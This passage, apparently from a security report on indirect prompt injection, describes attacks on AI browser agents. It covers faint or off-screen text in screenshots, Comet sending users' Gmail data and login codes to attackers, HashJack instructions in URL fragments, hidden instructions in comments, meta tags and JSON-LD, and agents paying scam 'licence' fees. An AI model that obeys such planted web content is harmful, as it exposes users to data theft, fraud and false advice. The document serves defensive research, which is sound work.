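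Zhang and colleagues tested how well models read such text by placing the harmless sentence "This is a line of text" over a phone's screen at five opacities from 2% to 20%, then showing the screenshots to six models that can process images. They tested each model 20 times at each opacity, and the models read the sentence in 596 of the 600 trials. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two others read it every time. The weakest, a small model built for phones, read it in 18 of 20 trials at 2% opacity.

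According to earlier vision research that the paper cites, people typically don't notice text below about 5% opacity. The experiment used an overlay from a malicious app, but a web page can produce the same pixels with one line of CSS. The sentence in the overlay contained no request, so the experiment measured only whether the text reached the model.

Very small text also stays legible in a screenshot, down to a limit. Letters must be a few pixels tall to have a recognisable shape, which rules out D and G. Slightly larger letters keep their shapes, although a visitor may mistake the line of text for a border or decoration. Software can enlarge the screenshot, and browsers draw small letters with more pixels on high-resolution displays.

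Developers can process the screenshot before the model receives it. Zhang and colleagues suggest increasing the contrast, which makes faint text either obvious or unreadable, but they consider this only partial protection. Blurring, which Murray's detector uses, would also remove pale grey small print if the developer applied too much.

Text can also be out of view because it's further down the page. An ordinary screenshot shows a sentence below a long article only if the agent has scrolled to it, and the user may not be watching when that happens. A full-page screenshot includes the sentence without scrolling, as a snapshot of the page structure normally does.

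An attacker can adapt trick F to reach agents that read full-page screenshots. These screenshots leave out text placed 9,999 pixels to the left, but text placed 9,999 pixels *down* makes the page longer, so the screenshot includes it. Few visitors would scroll through that much blank space to find it.

An agent that receives both inputs gets C to H from the snapshot and any faint text from the screenshot, so adding a screenshot doesn't remove hidden text from the model's input. Software could check the snapshot against the screenshot, as with Chrome's copy, but Playwright's guide doesn't mention this.

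### Perplexity's Comet

Comet, a browser that the AI search company Perplexity launched in July 2025, has accepted hidden instructions both in page text and in a screenshot. Its sidebar assistant can read the current page, use the browsing history and operate the browser, including on sites where the user is signed in.

Before the launch, Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits, which tested the assistant in April 2025 and described the results in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The testers built five attacks. In each, a user asked for a summary of a web page, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. One attack included a fake system warning with three accidental misspellings. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as a fraud and ignored it. Perplexity's security lead,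 Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before the launch.

On 25 July 2025, researchers at Brave found another way to give hidden instructions to the Comet browser. Chaikin and Sahib published the details in *Agentic Browser Security* on 20 August 2025. They put instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When the user pressed "Summarize the current webpage", Comet passed part of the page to its model, including the covered text, without separating the page text from the user's request.

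The assistant then looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply to the Reddit comment, so the attacker could use them to take over the account. The user did nothing after the first click. A spoiler tag hides text much like the panel over H, except that visitors can click to remove it. A screenshot taken before anyone clicked would probably not have contained the instructions.

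Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and released a fix, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone. After publishing, Brave found that the flaw still wasn't fully fixed and reported it again. According to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data. Brave had a commercial interest in the story because it makes a competing browser and is developing a similar assistant. However, it published the steps and a video.

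Comet lets users take a screenshot of a website and ask questions about it. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, 21 October 2025) showed that Comet could pick up and follow instructions written in faint light blue on yellow in these screenshots. The researchers couldn't tell whether separate character recognition software or the model itself had read the text, because Comet's code isn't public.

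The choice of colours matters because people read fine print mainly by differences in brightness, and pale blue and yellow are both bright. Zhang and colleagues report a related result on phones, where models read text that matched its surroundings in brightness and differed in colour by too little for people to see.

Brave reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and announced the next day that it would publish. Its timeline lists no reply or fix. On 6 October, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described hidden prompts that made Comet display phishing links, and Perplexity then raised the severity rating it had given ActiveFence's report.

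The same post from Brave describes nearly the opposite weakness in the Fellou browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated a page's visible text as trusted. When a user merely asked it to open a site, it sent the site's text to the model, where visible instructions could override the request even if a filter had removed all hidden text.

Perplexity has since added general defences. Comet asks for confirmation before important actions such as sending email, and notifies the user when it detects something suspicious, according to Evoke Security (2025). Perplexity also trained a detector, BrowseSafe, and built a set of realistic test pages with comments, banners and hidden elements. *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents* reports that the detector's F1 score on these pages is about 0.91. This is weaker evidence of how well it would stop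 an attacker who keeps changing the wording until something gets through.

Attacks on Comet still worked in June 2026. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) tested attacks against ten kinds of site, such as banks and email, three times each. When the destination was GitHub, a code-sharing site, the attacks succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts on Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23 of 30 on Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 12 of 30 on Atlas with GPT-5.5.

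That same month, the security company LayerX got AI browsers to treat their task as a game with its own rules. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) names Comet and Atlas among them. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most vendors hadn't fixed the problem by the end of June. These results show that Comet's model continued to follow instructions from web pages once it had read them, but not whether Brave's two methods still work.

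### Attack success with text and with pictures

Changing an agent's input also changes which attacks can reach it. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that malicious text in a comment or review works on agents of every design, while text inside an image works only on those that process images. Even when the text can reach an agent through either page structure or a screenshot, the model may obey it more often in one form than in the other.

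*RedTeamCUA* (2025) is the largest comparison. The researchers built copies of a forum, a file-sharing site and a chat service, and connected them to a virtual computer. They added malicious instructions to posts, documents and messages that the agent had to read for an ordinary task, such as installing a program. The instructions told the agent to delete a file, stop a service or send private data to the attacker. The researchers tested 864 cases, including variations in wording. They ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

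The cases were run with screenshots alone, and again with screenshots and the accessibility tree. In the table, "CUA" marks versions built for computer use. "Without checks" means Operator, OpenAI's agent, went ahead as if an inattentive user had approved everything.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded: screenshot | Attacks that succeeded: screenshot and tree | Ordinary tasks completed: screenshot | Ordinary tasks completed: screenshot and tree |
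|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 33.0% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 33.5% | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 54.2% | 80.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet CUA | 31.2% | 16.4% | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet CUA | 42.9% | 38.7% | 96.2% | 84.4% |
| Operator without checks | 30.9% | 20.7% | Not given | Not given |
| Operator | 7.6% | 8.5% | 76.8% | 60.6% |

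Adding the tree lowered attack success in six of the seven settings. It also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed, by 16 percentage points for Operator. Part of the safety gain could therefore come from agents getting less done. That can't explain all of it, because the agents also tried to carry out the malicious instructions less often in all seven settings. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate of attempts fell from 64% to 49%.

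The researchers suspect that models recognise an injection more easily when they can read it as text, but their own test gives this idea little support. They asked three models to spot the injections in 50 of the most successful cases. GPT-4.1 found 28% of them in the accessibility tree and 2% in screenshots, GPT-4o found 8% in the tree and 30% in screenshots, and o4-mini found 10% in each.

The TRAP benchmark made the reverse comparison, starting with the accessibility tree and adding a screenshot. On a calendar site, attacks on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the tree alone and 11 of 105 (10.5%) with both. The difference could easily be due to chance, though with so few runs the test could also have missed a real difference of several percentage points. The agent completed only about one in ten ordinary tasks, so the result may not apply to a more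 capable agent.

Neither study compared text alone with pictures alone. Khodayari and colleagues compared page representations, but they asked the models for summaries, not actions. In *RedTeamCUA*, the malicious text was visible on the page, so it reached the model in both conditions. If the attackers had hidden it with tricks C to H, only the agents given the accessibility tree would have received it. Input that included the tree was safer in the experiment, but it would then have been riskier than screenshots alone.

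The models in these comparisons are also now old. *RedTeamCUA* later tested newer screenshot-based Claude agents on 50 of its high-risk cases, running each task from start to finish. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 38 of 46 runs, partly because it was capable enough to finish what the attacker asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the injection and refused in 25 of 50 runs, and carried out the attack in the other 25.

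## HashJack and instructions after the # in a web address

Thirteen of the example page's fourteen hidden sentences come from the library's server. The other, sentence L, is in the link's URL fragment, the part after the # sign. In November 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that three AI assistants followed instructions written in URL fragments, and named the technique HashJack.

### What a fragment is for

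A fragment points to something inside a page or file. In MDN's *URI fragment* examples, `#syntax` makes the browser scroll to the element with that name, `#t=10,20` starts a video 10 seconds in, and `#:~:text=fragment` highlights the word "fragment" on the page.

The browser can do all this by itself once it has the page, so the server doesn't need the fragment. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the internet standard for web addresses, specifies that software splits off the fragment before requesting the page and that only the user agent, normally a browser, then interprets it. The standard also gives a political reason for this, which is to prevent publishers from denying other people the right to link to a particular part of a document.

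When someone opens a link with sentence L in it, the browser therefore sends the same request as for the plain page:

```
Link:     hours.html#L:%20The%20library%20closes%20at%209%20pm.
Request:  GET /hours.html
```

The `%20` codes stand for spaces. The server logs an ordinary visit to `hours.html`. According to HttpWatch's *6 Things You Should Know About Fragment URLs*, the fragment is also missing from the Referer header, which identifies where a visitor came from. A firewall that inspects requests therefore can't detect the fragment.

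The site's owner could still see the fragment by running a script in the page. Microsoft's *URL Fragments and Redirects* (2011) notes that JavaScript can read fragments, and Facebook used them in this way. The library could add a script that reports or clears strange fragments, but it would normally have no reason to do so on a page of opening hours.

### Sentence L and the honest library

The library can't delete the link above, because anyone can write it. The browser looks for an element named "L: The library closes at 9 pm.", finds none, and leaves the visitor at the top of the usual page. The address bar may show the false sentence, but with `%20` in place of each space and possibly cut short.

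An instruction after the # in a web address is not in the page's text, its accessibility tree or a screenshot of its contents. It reaches a model only if the assistant also sends the address as context for the user's question, as the Gemini panel does.

Fetch tools don't necessarily keep L from the model either. The tool requests only `hours.html`, but if the user pasted the whole link into the chat, the model has already read L. F5's *HashJack attack targets AI browsers and agentic AI systems* warns that company agents that sort email or answer support requests may also copy entire links into a model's prompt. F5, a security vendor, describes this as a possible attack, not one it has observed.

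### Cato's tests

*HashJack* (Simonovich, 25 November 2025) tested Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Google's Gemini in Chrome, which ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. The browsers were versions 138 and 139, from the summer of 2025. The attacker adds instructions to the address of a genuine site and sends out the link. The victim opens it, sees the normal page and asks the assistant an ordinary question, such as what new services a bank offers. The assistant then gives the model the full address along with the question.

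Simonovich tried six kinds of instruction, using demonstration sites:

| Result the attacker wanted | Comet | Copilot in Edge | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake support number or chat link | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user's account data sent to the attacker | Yes | No | No |
| False financial news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steps that weaken security or install malware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A false medicine dose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
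| A fake login link | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sixteen of the 18 combinations worked, though two products limited the damage. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link from the assistant, and Chrome often turned such links into Google searches. Neither measure changed the false text, so a user could still read a wrong dose or call a fake support number.

Comet had the most serious result. When a user asked about a loan, the assistant sent details such as the user's name, account number and transaction history to the attacker's server in a background request. Copilot and Gemini didn't do this because they couldn't fetch an address on their own.

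Simonovich doesn't say how many attempts were made, so a "yes" shows that an attack could work but not how often it did. Cato also sells network security products and recommends them in the post. But the browser makers' findings support the basic result. A Chromium engineer reproduced the behaviour, Microsoft confirmed it, and Perplexity eventually rated it critical.

The same prompts failed on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas. In Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*, Simonovich explains that Claude for Chrome had no direct access to the fragment, so the instructions never reached the model. There is no published explanation for Atlas. It may also have kept the fragment from its model, or the model may have received the instructions but not followed them. Mascellino reported that Atlas did follow injected instructions in LayerX's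 game in June 2026.

Cato calls HashJack the first known indirect prompt injection that can use any legitimate website. A month earlier, *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) had already listed fragments among the parts of an address that can carry an injection, along with the path and the query (the part after a question mark). But Cato had privately reported its attack to Perplexity in July, and it demonstrated the attack on products that people were using.

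### How it differs from hiding text with CSS

White or off-screen text is part of the page, so it can reach the assistant of everyone who visits. Instructions after the # affect only people who open the crafted link, and in Cato's tests those people also had to ask the assistant something. Simonovich told Help Net Security that these steps make widespread exploitation unlikely.

A HashJack attacker doesn't need to control a website. To plant white text on a bank's page, an attacker has to break into the site or find a place where visitors can post, but anyone can write a link to the bank and add instructions after the #. The attacker can also tailor the link to one person. The usual advice to check that the domain is genuine doesn't help, because the link uses the bank's real domain.

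Defences against CSS tricks don't help either. A program that compares the page's text with its rendered image will find that they match. A search engine has no reason to penalise the site, and an owner who searches the page's code for the false sentence won't find it.

Cato emphasises that the fragment is never visible to network defences, which is true of the request for the page. But the link also has to reach the victim. If it comes by email, a mail filter can read the whole address in the message. If it is on another website, the whole address is in that page's HTML. And when Comet sent out account data, the request to the attacker's server was ordinary network traffic that a company could have blocked.

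### How the three vendors responded

Simonovich reported the problem to Perplexity on 30 July 2025, got no response, and turned to Bugcrowd, a service that handles bug reports for companies. Bugcrowd closed the case on 19 August because it saw no security impact. It reopened the case two days later, after Simonovich sent more scenarios, but nothing further happened until 10 October, when Perplexity admitted mishandling the report. A first fix followed on 27 October and the final one on 18 November, 111 days after the original report.

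Microsoft acknowledged the report the day it arrived, 20 August, confirmed the issue on 12 September, and reported a fix on 27 October. It said it had also dealt with similar variants. In its statement, Microsoft didn't say whether Copilot still receives the fragment, so the fix may have removed the text, changed how the model treats it, or both.

Google received a report through Chrome's bug programme on 23 August. It accepted only one low-severity bug, in which Chrome sometimes failed to turn the assistant's links into searches. Google then directed Simonovich to its programme for reporting abuse of its products. It closed the second report on 3 October, two days after receiving it, as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

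According to Simonovich's account in Help Net Security, Google doesn't count control over a model's output as a security vulnerability, even when the output is misleading or harmful. It called the effect "social engineering" and said no security boundary had been broken. Google did not respond to Hurley's request for comment for *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL*.

Google's published policies make a similar distinction. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* describes an addition to Chrome's security FAQ that treats harmful actions by the AI as security issues, but not strange or wrong answers. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* include injections that victims can't see and that change the victim's account. They exclude misleading content that people generate "in your own session". Neither the inclusion nor the exclusion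 fits HashJack's false answers, because they appear in the victim's session but somebody else caused them.

On 8 December 2025, Google described new protections for the agent it was about to add to Chrome. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a separate model reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. This model receives only a description of the action, so text from the web can't influence it directly. Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can use, asks the user before purchases and messages, and checks every page for prompt injections.

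Those measures matter for HashJack because an agent can send out account data, which Gemini could not do in Cato's test. A veto on actions could stop the data from leaving, but it would not prevent a false dose in a written answer. Parker doesn't say whether the injection check covers the page's address. Google has not publicly announced any change to Gemini's handling of fragments in 2026, and Cato's timeline still ends with the issue unresolved.

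### Browser, assistant or model

The browser followed the standard by not sending the fragment to the web server. Browser developers regard the fragment as a place for commands. Bokan (2019), proposing an addition to it, called it a convenient place for "UA targeted instructions", where UA means the user agent, in this case the browser. But a browser recognises only a few commands, such as scrolling to a heading, and ignores the rest. A language model has no fixed list of commands, so any sentence in the fragment may work as one.

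The model is partly responsible because it followed text the user hadn't written. Training can make this less likely, but it offers little protection against sentence L, which is a false statement rather than an instruction.

That leaves the assistant, the software that assembles the prompt. Simonovich blames both the model's weakness and the decision to send it full addresses, but the decision is much easier to change. Claude for Chrome worked without direct access to the fragment, the part of the address after the #. The assistant's developers also knew, or could have known, that the fragment may come from a stranger.

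Google's argument has some merit. A wrong answer usually causes harm only if the user acts on it, and a bug programme that paid for every wrong answer would receive a huge number of reports. However, a product may need to change even if the report does not earn a reward. In ordinary social engineering, a stranger persuades the victim directly, whereas here the victim visits a genuine site, asks a reasonable question, and gets the attacker's words from an assistant that Google supplied.

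### What removing fragments would break

F5 recommends cutting off the fragment before a model reads an address, which takes one line of Python:

```
url = url.split("#")[0]
```

If the assistant removes the text after the # only from the model's copy of the address, the browser still has the full address and the page works as before. With an ordinary section link, the model's copy no longer shows which heading the user jumped to, although the assistant could separately indicate which part of the page is on the screen.

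Removing the fragment does little harm to links that point to a passage, because browsers already remove part of it. WICG's *URL Fragment Text Directives*, a draft specification from a web standards group, requires browsers to remove `:~:` and everything after it from the open page's address, so that this text can't interfere with the site's scripts. Mozilla's compatibility data lists support for this feature in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari. If a user asks about the highlighted passage, the assistant can send the matching words from the page. An attacker could then choose which words to highlight but couldn't add any.

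Single-page applications, which load one page and use scripts to change what it shows, are a harder case because some record the current view in the fragment. Nielsen, in *Scroll to Text Fragments*, recalls that Twitter's old addresses had the form `twitter.com/#!/user/id`. Removing the fragment from the model's copy doesn't affect questions about the open view. But if an agent later uses the shortened address to return to a user's profile, it will land on Twitter's front page. The assistant could avoid this by storing the full address and giving the model a short label for it, as Playwright does with buttons.

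For agents that follow links automatically, F5 also suggests disabling fragments in the browser by setting `window.location.hash` to an empty string. That changes the live page and could send a single-page application back to its start screen, so F5 limits the advice to controlled environments.

Removing the fragment also keeps access tokens from the model. Some login systems put these tokens in the fragment when they send a user back to a site, and anyone who obtains one may be able to use the account. A model can answer questions about the page without the token.

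The assistant also has to decide how to handle links on the page. The WICG rule applies to the address of the open page but not to links on that page, and a converter that writes links in Markdown normally includes their full addresses. A link labelled "Library hours" could therefore carry L into the model's input from another site without the user clicking it. Cato didn't test this route.

Even if an assistant removed everything after the #, an attacker could put the false sentence after a question mark instead, as in `hours.html?note=` followed by the sentence. Many servers would ignore the unknown note and return the normal page. The trick would be less secret, because the library's log would record the sentence. But an assistant can't delete everything after a question mark, because many sites use that part to identify the page.

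## HTML comments, meta tags and JSON-LD

A page's HTML includes text that browsers aren't supposed to display. On the example page, sentence I is in a comment, J is in a meta description and K is in a block of JSON-LD. An attacker needs no CSS to hide these sentences, and selecting the whole page won't reveal them. But many tools discard these parts of the HTML before a model reads the page.

### What they are for

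Browsers don't normally display HTML comments, meta tags or JSON-LD on the page. A comment isn't a text node, a meta tag's words are in an attribute, and JSON-LD sits in a `script` element, which browsers hide by default. Developers write comments for whoever edits the code next, for example to explain a workaround.

Meta tags describe the page as a whole. A search engine may show the meta description under the page's title in its results. Open Graph tags, such as `og:title` and `og:description`, supply the preview that appears when somebody posts a link in a chat or on a social network.

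JSON-LD labels facts so that software doesn't have to guess what they mean. Williams-Cook, in *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*, gives the example of "Apple", which can be a fruit, a company or a record label. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex built a shared vocabulary for these labels, called Schema.org. An honest block for the library might look like this:

```
<script type="application/ld+json">
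{"@context": "https://schema.org", "@type": "Library",
 "openingHours": "Mo-Fr 09:00-18:00"}
</script>
```

The JSON-LD block repeats facts from the visible page, so the two can differ even without an attack. If the library changes its closing time from 6 pm to 5 pm and somebody updates only the visible line, the JSON-LD still lists 6 pm. Two other formats, microdata and RDFa, avoid the repetition by labeling the visible text itself.

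### Sentences I, J and K on different routes

The table shows which sentences a model would receive in each form of the page, based on how each route works rather than on a test of the example page.

| What the model receives | I, comment | J, meta description | K, JSON-LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main text from a converter | No | No | Usually no, but yes with Turndown's default settings |
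| Main text plus the page's description | No | Yes | Usually no |
| Link preview | No | Possibly | No |
| Search engine's result | No | Often | Possibly, as separate facts |
| Accessibility snapshot | No | No | No |
| Screenshot | No | No | No |

J has the most routes to an AI system because other software copies the description that contains it. Suppose somebody posts the library's address in an office chat. The chat service downloads the page and shows its title and description under the link. An assistant that summarises the chat then reads J without opening the page. Khodayari and colleagues found that many of the prompts in live pages' meta tags were in Open Graph tags, which link previews can copy to other systems. People in the chat can also read the preview, so J is invisible only on the library's own page.

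K may reach a model through a search engine's database. In a forum post in *Do LLMs actually read your schema?*, CarlosFerreiro (2026) recalls that Fabrice Canel of Bing and Ryan Levering of Google both told audiences in 2025 that structured data helps their companies' AI systems. Williams-Cook disputes the account of Canel's remarks and says the published quotation was about a service for reporting updated pages. CarlosFerreiro replies that Canel commented on the published report without correcting it. Even if both companies use JSON-LD this way, their software might turn it into separate facts and discard a sentence like K.

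JSON-LD is less likely to reach a model through training. Williams-Cook points out that FineWeb, a public training dataset of 15 trillion tokens, uses text extracted with Trafilatura, which ignores the `script` elements that hold JSON-LD.

### Which assistants read them

In March 2026 Writesonic, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, hid 62 invented code words in different parts of a page and had six assistants (Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) open it and list the codes they could see. None reported the codes in the HTML comment, the meta description or the JSON-LD. Five reported the code hidden with `display:none`, and all six reported those hidden with `visibility:hidden` and zero opacity. Because the same assistants opened the same page, this is good evidence that live fetching treats text hidden with CSS differently from text in the other three places.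 Some metadata was still read, as five assistants reported the code in the page's title and two reported the one in `og:title`.

searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* describes an earlier test with invented products whose prices were in different parts of the page. None of the five AI systems found the price of €8.99 that appeared only in JSON-LD. However, Claude found no prices at all, even visible ones, so its failure says little about JSON-LD. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode answered from search indexes and missed most of the products. The useful results are those for ChatGPT and Gemini, which found the prices in the visible HTML but not the ones in JSON-LD or hidden microdata.

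Other tests had mostly similar results. The Chancery Lane Project (2026), a legal non-profit, tried JSON-LD on its own website and found it largely invisible to AI search, then put the same information in readable Markdown, which worked better. Dejan saw no sign that structured data reached GPT-5 through OpenAI's browsing tool, though that finding rests partly on the model's own account. Search Engine Roundtable's *Structured Data Does Not Help With Visibility In AI Search* reports a test by Julio C. Guevara, who gave ChatGPT and Gemini a page with only structured data and found no benefit.

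*When Bots Browse* tested ten agents on 15 ways of embedding a product recommendation in a web page. According to The Pricer, which also published results from the study, no agent mentioned the product when the recommendation was in JSON-LD, an Open Graph tag, a custom meta tag or a comment. Microdata, RDFa and a similar format each worked with five agents. But five agents also didn't mention the product when the recommendation was visible in the article text, so an agent's failure to mention the product doesn't prove that the text never reached it.

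Williams-Cook got the opposite result. He built a page for an imaginary duck T-shirt company and put its address only in a JSON-LD block, under invented field names such as `puddle` and `featherCode`. ChatGPT and Perplexity both returned the address. Since none of the fields exist in Schema.org, he concluded that both products had read the block as ordinary text. He concedes that a product could also have tried to read it as structured data first, then fallen back on the text.

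One possible reason for the disagreement is that an assistant can get a page in two ways. Advanced Web Ranking's *Trust the Log, Not the Chatbot* distinguishes a live fetch, made when the user asks, from an index that a crawler built earlier. Different software may process the page in each case. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026) says that Williams-Cook waited before asking his question, which would have given a crawler time to visit. The products may also have changed between tests.

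The questions also differed. Williams-Cook asked for one missing fact, while Writesonic asked for a list of everything the assistants could find, and a model may leave items out of a long list. An assistant can also be wrong about what it received. Advanced Web Ranking describes a test in which Perplexity said it couldn't access a page that its crawler had just downloaded.

The positive result is therefore stronger evidence than any single failure, because the address in the answer was invented and at first existed only in the JSON-LD. Together, the negative results suggest that live fetch tools usually drop HTML comments, meta tags and JSON-LD, but a website owner can't rely on every product doing so.

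Seer Interactive tested whether meta descriptions attract AI crawlers. It removed or replaced the descriptions on 21 busy pages and compared them with 10 unchanged ones. Crawler visits rose in every group, and the estimated effect of the change was −1.3%, which Seer considers statistically zero. The test doesn't show whether a model received the descriptions, since a crawler may visit a page and discard its metadata.

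### An experiment with 280 web pages

If a tool does pass the HTML source to a model, the model may follow an instruction in it. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested this on static pages such as blogs, product lists and tutorials. They made two versions of each page, one ordinary and one with a hidden instruction. The paper reports 282 pages in total, 141 of them altered, but its results cover 140 altered pages.

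Each altered page used one of eight hiding methods, chosen at random. The researchers put the pages online, opened them with Playwright and extracted the full HTML and the rendered text. They gave both to Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B and asked each model for a one-paragraph summary. Then they read the summaries of the altered pages and counted an injection as successful if the hidden instruction had influenced the summary.

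| Hiding method | Successes, Llama 4 Scout | Successes, Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta description | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Zero opacity | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden `script` element | 2 | 0 |
| `display:none` | 0 | 0 |
| ARIA label | 0 | 0 |
| Image alt text | 0 | 0 |
| Encoded text in an attribute | 0 | 0 |
| **All altered pages** | **41 of 140 (29.3%)** | **22 of 140 (15.7%)** |

In one case, a meta tag added to a page of customer reviews contained an instruction to summarise like a pirate. Llama's summary of the original page was neutral, but its summary of the altered page began "Avast ye, matey!"

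The researchers also compared the summaries of each page's two versions by computer. One measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has *L* words and the summaries have *m* and *n* words, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

The other measure uses SBERT, a small language model, to turn each summary into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and lower when the meanings differ.

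| Average similarity | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.301 | 0.327 |
| SBERT | 0.698 | 0.695 |

These averages are of little use for judging the attacks. A model may word its summary differently each time it reads the same page, and the paper gives no scores for two summaries of an unaltered page for comparison. The SBERT averages are also almost equal, although the injections succeeded nearly twice as often with Llama. ROUGE-L scores can also be high despite serious errors. "The library closes at 6 pm" and "The library closes at 9 pm" share five of their six words, so they score 0.83 even though one closing time is wrong.

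The manual counts are more useful, but they support only a rough comparison of methods. Random assignment would put about 17 or 18 pages in each group on average. If the groups were close to that size, the meta description changed Llama's summary on nearly every page, while the `display:none` instruction never did. Both instructions are in the raw HTML, so access to the text can't explain the difference. Their wording or position might, but the experiment didn't test either one separately. The paper also combines the results for raw HTML and rendered text, although a meta description or comment could have reached the model only through the HTML.

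The two models tested can't represent all the models in use, and newer ones have since replaced both. The pages were static, and at least some contained little real information. The neutral summary of the reviews page described its text as nonsensical business jargon, so the page had little real content to outweigh the hidden instruction. A model may also be more likely to follow a request to talk like a pirate than a request for money, because the first is more harmless. Each page had only one hidden instruction, but an attacker can repeat the same instruction in a meta tag, a comment and an off-screen paragraph.

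### Phishing detectors that need the source

Some security tools, such as phishing detectors, have to read a page's HTML because it may contain evidence of fraud. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built fake login pages imitating ten known brands and added 25 messages in eight places, including the meta description, the title and comments, which produced 2,000 altered pages. Four models received each page's HTML, screenshot and address, and had to decide whether the page was phishing.

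All the models had correctly identified the pages without the messages. With the messages and a short, simple prompt, the attack succeeded on 39.9% of pages with GPT-5, 64.7% with Gemma 3, 65.1% with Grok 4 Fast and 84.7% with Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers counted refusals and unusable answers as successes for the attacker because either would stop an automated detector from working. Messages in metadata, scripts, comments and CSS-hidden elements generally worked better than messages the models had to read from the rendered page.

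The most effective messages were false explanations, such as a claim that the page was part of a university's security training. With the simple prompt, these succeeded against GPT-5 in 58.3% of cases and Grok in 97.3%. Like the altered résumé in SPLX's test, they don't need to contain a command that a filter could catch.

A detector can't just delete the metadata, because it may help identify which brand the page is imitating. The researchers instead marked all web content as untrusted, supplied the brand's genuine domains from a separate list and checked the answer's format. This reduced attack success to 0.3% with GPT-5, but only to 61.7% with Llama. It also raised the share of legitimate websites that Gemma flagged as phishing from 6.5% with the simple prompt to 25.2%.

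### Metadata in live scams

Attackers already use JSON-LD to seek payments. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as documentation for a Python library. In the site's JSON-LD, the attackers claimed that a missing licence was causing an error and offered a $3 developer licence, with a payment link, as the solution. They also put similar instructions for AI agents in an off-screen block, hidden like sentence F.

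Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models. Four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler suggests that agents may give structured data more weight than ordinary text. The test can't confirm that, because the off-screen block contained the same request and the page also displayed payment options to people.

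Meta tags can also hold text that AI systems read but readers don't see. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with a meta tag meant to direct an agent's payment to a donation link.

### Comments in agent skill files

HTML comments can also hide instructions in files that aren't web pages. Programming agents use skills, which are Markdown files that explain how to do a task and which tools to use. These files can contain HTML comments. A reviewer who reads the formatted version doesn't see the comments, but the agent may give its model the source, which includes them.

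Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air to format some code, using either a clean skill or the same skill with a malicious comment at the end. The comment called for tools that could read secrets on the computer and send data to an outside server. Both models mentioned those tools only when the comment was present. When the researchers added a short warning to treat skills as untrusted and not to read or send sensitive data without permission, both models did not follow the comment and reported it to the user.

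The experiment shows that a comment a reviewer wouldn't notice can reach the model and change its plan. The paper gives only a yes or no for each condition, with two models and one task, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the answer named one of the tools, even if no tool ran, so a real agent's permission checks might still have prevented harm.

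The researchers recommend either removing comments before the model reads a skill or making sure reviewers see the same text as the model. Claude Code already removes some comments from `CLAUDE.md`, a similar file that holds a project's standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it strips comments that stand as separate blocks before adding the file to the model's context, so that people can leave notes for each other without using up tokens. Comments inside code blocks stay in, and Claude sees all the comments if it opens `CLAUDE.md` with its ordinary file-reading tool.

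## A scam advertisement with 24 hidden prompts, some written by script

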